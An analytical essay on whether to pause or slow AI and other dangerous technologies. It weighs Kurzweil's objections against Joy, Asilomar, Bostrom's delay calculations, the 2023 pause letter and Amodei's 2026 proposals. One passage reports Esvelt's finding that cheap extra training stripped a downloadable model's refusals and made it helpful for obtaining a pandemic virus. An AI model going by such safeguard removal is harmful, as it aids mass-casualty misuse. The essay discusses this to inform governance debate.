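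The treaty is a mixed precedent. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it. Joy conceded that enforcing relinquishment would require inspecting commercial research on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

Joy also reported that Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which may be the closest Kurzweil has come to giving a probability of disaster. Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil's estimate is compatible with that figure, and even with a risk of 49%. He and Joy disagreed much less about the danger than about how to respond to it.

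### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with Joy that people should relinquish some research, but wanted much narrower limits. He argued that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a whole because it results from engineers in many fields making things smaller for their own reasons, not from a single project.

Kurzweil had three main objections to giving up whole fields of research. The first was that sick people would lose treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research had stopped because somebody might misuse it. The second, which he made in 2005, was that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the technology. The third was that research would continue underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on dangerous expertise.

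Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, combined with faster work on defences. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that engineers should not build devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Max More took a similar position in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already studied the dangers.

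Kurzweil's own plan would also restrict people's freedom somewhat, which weakens the objection about enforcement. In 2000 he wanted the police to use computer-assisted surveillance. In 2005 he went further and wrote that once people had software running in their bodies and brains, governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. Inspecting large data centres would be much less intrusive than monitoring that software.

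The objection about underground research is also weaker for today's leading AI than for biology. A student could misuse a virus in a college laboratory, but training a leading AI model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, which is hard to hide. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes advice from the research organisation RAND that the United States should monitor the computing used for AI and develop technology for verifying agreements.

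Monitoring would get harder over time as AI became cheaper to train. By Kurzweil's recent figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, and algorithms have been improving about threefold a year. Together, these trends make a given level of AI about five times cheaper to train each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $40 million in two years and less than $2 million in four. A halt that also slowed research on algorithms would slow this decline, but inspectors would still have to watch more and more places. These figures support Kurzweil's view that nobody can give up a computing technology for ever. They also suggest that governments could enforce a pause of a few years, and that the best time to do so is while training still requires huge data centres.

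### A genome he did not want published

In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy agreed on a case where scientists had gone too far. Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the US government had put its complete genome online. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They argued that it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a terrorist would not need plutonium to use it and the virus could kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill a million.

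Kurzweil and Joy thought scientists could keep studying the virus and publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped to make it deadly, but should share the full genome only with colleagues who had given security assurances. They also wanted international agreements on such publications and a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

Kurzweil had taken a different view of secrecy in a book published a month earlier, arguing that people had controlled computer viruses because knowledge about them was widely available, and that restricting it would have made everyone less safe. He could reconcile the two positions by pointing out, as he does in the book, that defences respond quickly in software and slowly in medicine. A company can release a software fix within days, but a vaccine takes much longer. On this reasoning, openness is safest where defenders can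 act at least as fast as attackers.

The genome was also unusually easy to restrict because scientists could separate the useful findings from the full sequence. Useful and dangerous capabilities can't be separated as cleanly in a general AI system, because the same understanding of biology helps people design both medicines and weapons.

### Asilomar began with a pause

The Asilomar conference, which Kurzweil credits with keeping genetic engineering safe, followed a moratorium that his 2014 TIME essay leaves out.

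In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar to decide how to proceed. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The more dangerous experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes, would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as the expected harm did not appear.

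Asilomar is therefore better evidence for a short, specific pause than for pressing ahead. Kurzweil mentions the moratorium in his 2005 book and accepts that "well-defined and targeted" moratoriums may be necessary from time to time. By his own standards, a well-defined pause in training the most powerful AI could be acceptable.

But a pause would be harder to arrange for AI. In 1975 most of the biologists worked in universities and depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Today's leading AI developers are companies with billions of dollars at stake. The biologists could also make their experiments safer by using weaker bacteria, whereas AI companies compete to build the most capable systems. Kurzweil himself does not expect anyone to contain a superintelligence.

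The good safety record may also owe less to the guidelines than Kurzweil suggests. Most of the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than the biologists had feared, so low risk alone could explain the long period without accidents. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop and then resume, but it is weak evidence that guidelines can control a technology whose dangers are as great as people fear.

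### What a long peace can prove

Kurzweil also takes comfort from the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). According to Kurzweil's summary in TIME, the rate of death in war has fallen by a factor of hundreds over six centuries and the murder rate by a factor of tens. Kurzweil concludes that continuing to improve society is the best protection against destructive conflict in a world with AI.

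In 2016, the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb challenged this kind of reasoning about war. They studied about 2,000 years of conflicts and found that a few enormous wars caused a large share of the deaths. Averages from such data are unreliable because one more enormous war can change them greatly. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that a war killing at least 10 million people happens about once a century on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is about a 50% chance of going 70 years without one. The peace between great powers since 1945 could therefore be a lasting improvement or an ordinary gap between enormous wars.

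Their criticism doesn't apply to murder, which is common enough for researchers to measure changes reliably. Pinker has also replied that he was describing the past and never claimed that another great war was impossible. The criticism applies more strongly to Kurzweil's use of the book than to the book itself, because Kurzweil needs a prediction about rare disasters. An AI catastrophe would be more like a world war than a murder, and decades without one would be weak evidence about the chance of one next year.

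### AI in two billion hands

Kurzweil's 2014 claim that AI was already in one or two billion hands anticipated how widely it would be used. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its AI assistant in May 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that October.

Far fewer people control the technology than use it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models. Users cannot decide what these companies build next, and a company can change or withdraw its models. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says he is uncomfortable that private companies are building this technology and would prefer some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments. He fears that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

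Kurzweil could answer that companies should release models for anyone to download and run, so that many people control them as well as use them. This would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else. But it would also give powerful tools to the people Kurzweil and Joy wanted to keep away from the influenza genome.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) makes this danger central to his case that superintelligence could cause extinction. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet, but he thinks superintelligent systems might find one much sooner than human scientists would. His example of a group that might use one is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. The cult had more than 10,000 members, some with scientific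 training, and made chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people. It tried to kill far more but lacked the competence, which an expert assistant might have supplied.

If one person in a hundred million wanted to use such a recipe, there would be twenty of them among two billion users. If defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each one, they would have only a 36% chance of stopping all twenty. Spreading AI among more people would also add defenders, but they would have to stop every attempt if a single success would be catastrophic.

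Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this will be enough. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a downloadable model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Militaries and people who want unrestricted access to knowledge may also build models that don't refuse. Even if every company aligned its own models perfectly, that would not solve the problem as long as someone else could build one without the same safeguards.

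Nielsen also rejects Kurzweil's hope that enhancing people would make the world safer. If enhanced people could discover more, they would also be more capable of finding a recipe for ruin, which would be just as dangerous as one found by an artificial mind.

Nielsen's argument depends on whether such a recipe exists and whether defences against it are possible. He accepts that people have usually dealt with the problems of new technologies as they arose, and expects this to keep working in the short term. His example of mirror bacteria gives Kurzweil some support. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards them recently published a warning and gave up the work. This is the sort of narrow relinquishment that Kurzweil recommended in 2000. It worked because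 the scientists recognised the danger before anyone had built the organism, and because only a few people had the skills to build it. Widely available superintelligence would remove the second advantage.

Wide access to AI protects people against a tyrant better than against a terrorist. How widely a system should be shared may depend on what it can do. Two billion people can safely use a program that translates conversations, but probably very few should have access to one that can design a pandemic virus.

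### How many lives does a delay cost?

Kurzweil's strongest objection to slowing down is that people die while they wait for cures. In 2005 he complained that regulators focus on the risks of new treatments and give too little weight to the people who die without them. He claimed that each year of delay in treating heart disease leads to a million American deaths. About 900,000 Americans a year were then dying of all cardiovascular diseases combined, so his figure assumes the treatments would save nearly all of them.

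Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay, depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, across the reachable universe and over billions of years. On this view, delay wastes resources that could support enormous numbers of people, but extinction would be far worse because it would prevent all those lives. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

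In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered only the interests of people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die without great advances in medicine. Suppose a person has 40 years left but would live for another 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely. Building it would give that person a longer expected lifespan than never building it, even if the chance of disaster were as high as 97%.

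Few people propose never building it, so the more useful question is how much safer it would have to become during a delay. Let m be the chance that a person dies during the delay. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe without the delay and p₁ the risk afterwards. If superintelligence would save everyone who lived to see it arrive safely, a delay improves that person's chances when

(1 − m)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

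The table assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe without the delay. This is the top of the range Geoffrey Hinton gives, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026).

| Person | Approximate chance of dying within a year | Fall in risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| American aged 20 | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| Average person worldwide | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
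| American man aged 78, Kurzweil's age | 5% | 4.2 percentage points |

An old person can therefore reasonably want to go faster than a young one, even if they agree on the facts. For the average person, though, a small improvement in safety is enough to justify a delay. If a year of safety research reduced the risk from 20% to 19%, the delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it.

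The calculation also overstates how many deaths a delay would cause. It assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, but new treatments would still need trials, and many people would die before they could get them. Developers could also keep using existing AI for medical research while they delayed more powerful models. But a year of delay might make patients wait without making superintelligence any safer, if it produced no useful safety research or helped a less careful developer catch up.

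In a 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that in many of the cases he considers, developers should reach the required capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. A month of waiting would be most useful near the end, because researchers can learn more from a nearly finished system than from speculating about one. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### The 2023 pause letter

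In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported the letter's release in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he said that this criterion was too vague to be practical, and that laboratories that paused could fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also thought a pause would sacrifice progress in medicine, education and renewable energy. He wanted a "more tailored" way to deal with the safety problems but did not describe one.

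The complaint about vagueness was fair, but the problem was fixable. The European Union's AI Act later used a threshold for training computation to identify models that need stricter rules. Computation is an imperfect measure of how powerful a model is, but a company can tell whether its model exceeds the threshold.

His point about lost benefits is less convincing against this letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect systems already on the market. Doctors and scientists could have kept using GPT-4, so the proposal was much narrower than the relinquishment Kurzweil had opposed in 2000.

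Kurzweil correctly predicted that a voluntary pause would fail. The Guardian (2023) reported that by September 2023 more than 30,000 people had signed the letter and the laboratories had not paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected them to stop and blamed a "race to the bottom". But a race in which careful laboratories fall behind is also a reason for governments to step in.

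### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, the proposals to slow down came from inside the AI companies. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, having democratic governments and companies govern the pace together, and seeking an agreement with China on AI safety. Altman and Musk supported him. Amodei told CBS News that "the toughest dilemma" was whether to slow down if China would not.

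On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", for reasons close to Kurzweil's: AI will bring great benefits, and authoritarian countries might build it first. But he now thinks developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI. Someone can therefore share Kurzweil's main reasons for rejecting a ban and still want to go more slowly.

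Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build more capable ones.

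Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait like this for 60 to 90 days. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that regulators could extend the wait. They could also block the training or use of a model that did not meet the safety standards for its capability level.

A waiting period has the most effect when progress is fastest. In Chan and colleagues' model of fully automated AI research, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, and nine doublings take about 17 months. The table shows what would happen if each doubling required one new AI model and one waiting period.

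| Wait before each doubling | Months for nine doublings | Months for the ninth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.5 |
| 14 days | 21 | 1.0 |
| 60 days | 35 | 2.5 |
| 90 days | 44 | 3.5 |

Even a 14-day wait would double the length of the last step. A wait of 60 to 90 days would at least double the total time and prevent the gap between generations from shrinking towards zero. But the rule works only if the company keeps the new model out of research on more powerful systems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rule exempts safety research and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety.

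The same article objects that outsiders cannot check the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. The company disclosed the delay to investors before its shares began trading on 19 November, and it kept releasing new products throughout the autumn. These are good reasons to want independent inspectors, but they don't show that the delay is fake. The article also accepts that some part of the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risks.

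Other critics think the calls to slow down ask for too much or too little. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) rejects both Amodei's appeal and Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. He also notes that the White House pushed back against the September essay. In Congress, Common Dreams reports, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

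Kurzweil does not seem to have commented publicly on Amodei's proposals, although Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) included him among six people giving their views on AI and the Singularity in November. The proposals avoid much of what he disliked about the 2023 letter. Doctors could keep using existing models, and a 60-day wait is easier to define than a limit on power. The law would put American developers under the same rules, but companies in other countries could still get ahead. A company that slows down alone will be overtaken once it has used up its lead, so the coordination problem Kurzweil identified is still the main obstacle.

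OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit a few hours after Amodei's second essay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman: "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Altman would raise the limits as safety measures improved and "as human capabilities grow". Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machines by enhancing themselves, whereas Altman would hold the machines back until people were ready. If enhancement came ten years late under Altman's plan, people would wait longer for the benefits of superintelligence but would not spend those years with machines far more intelligent than they were. The plan would require governments to agree on how to measure the gap between human and machine intelligence, and "how smart" is at least as vague as "more powerful than GPT-4".
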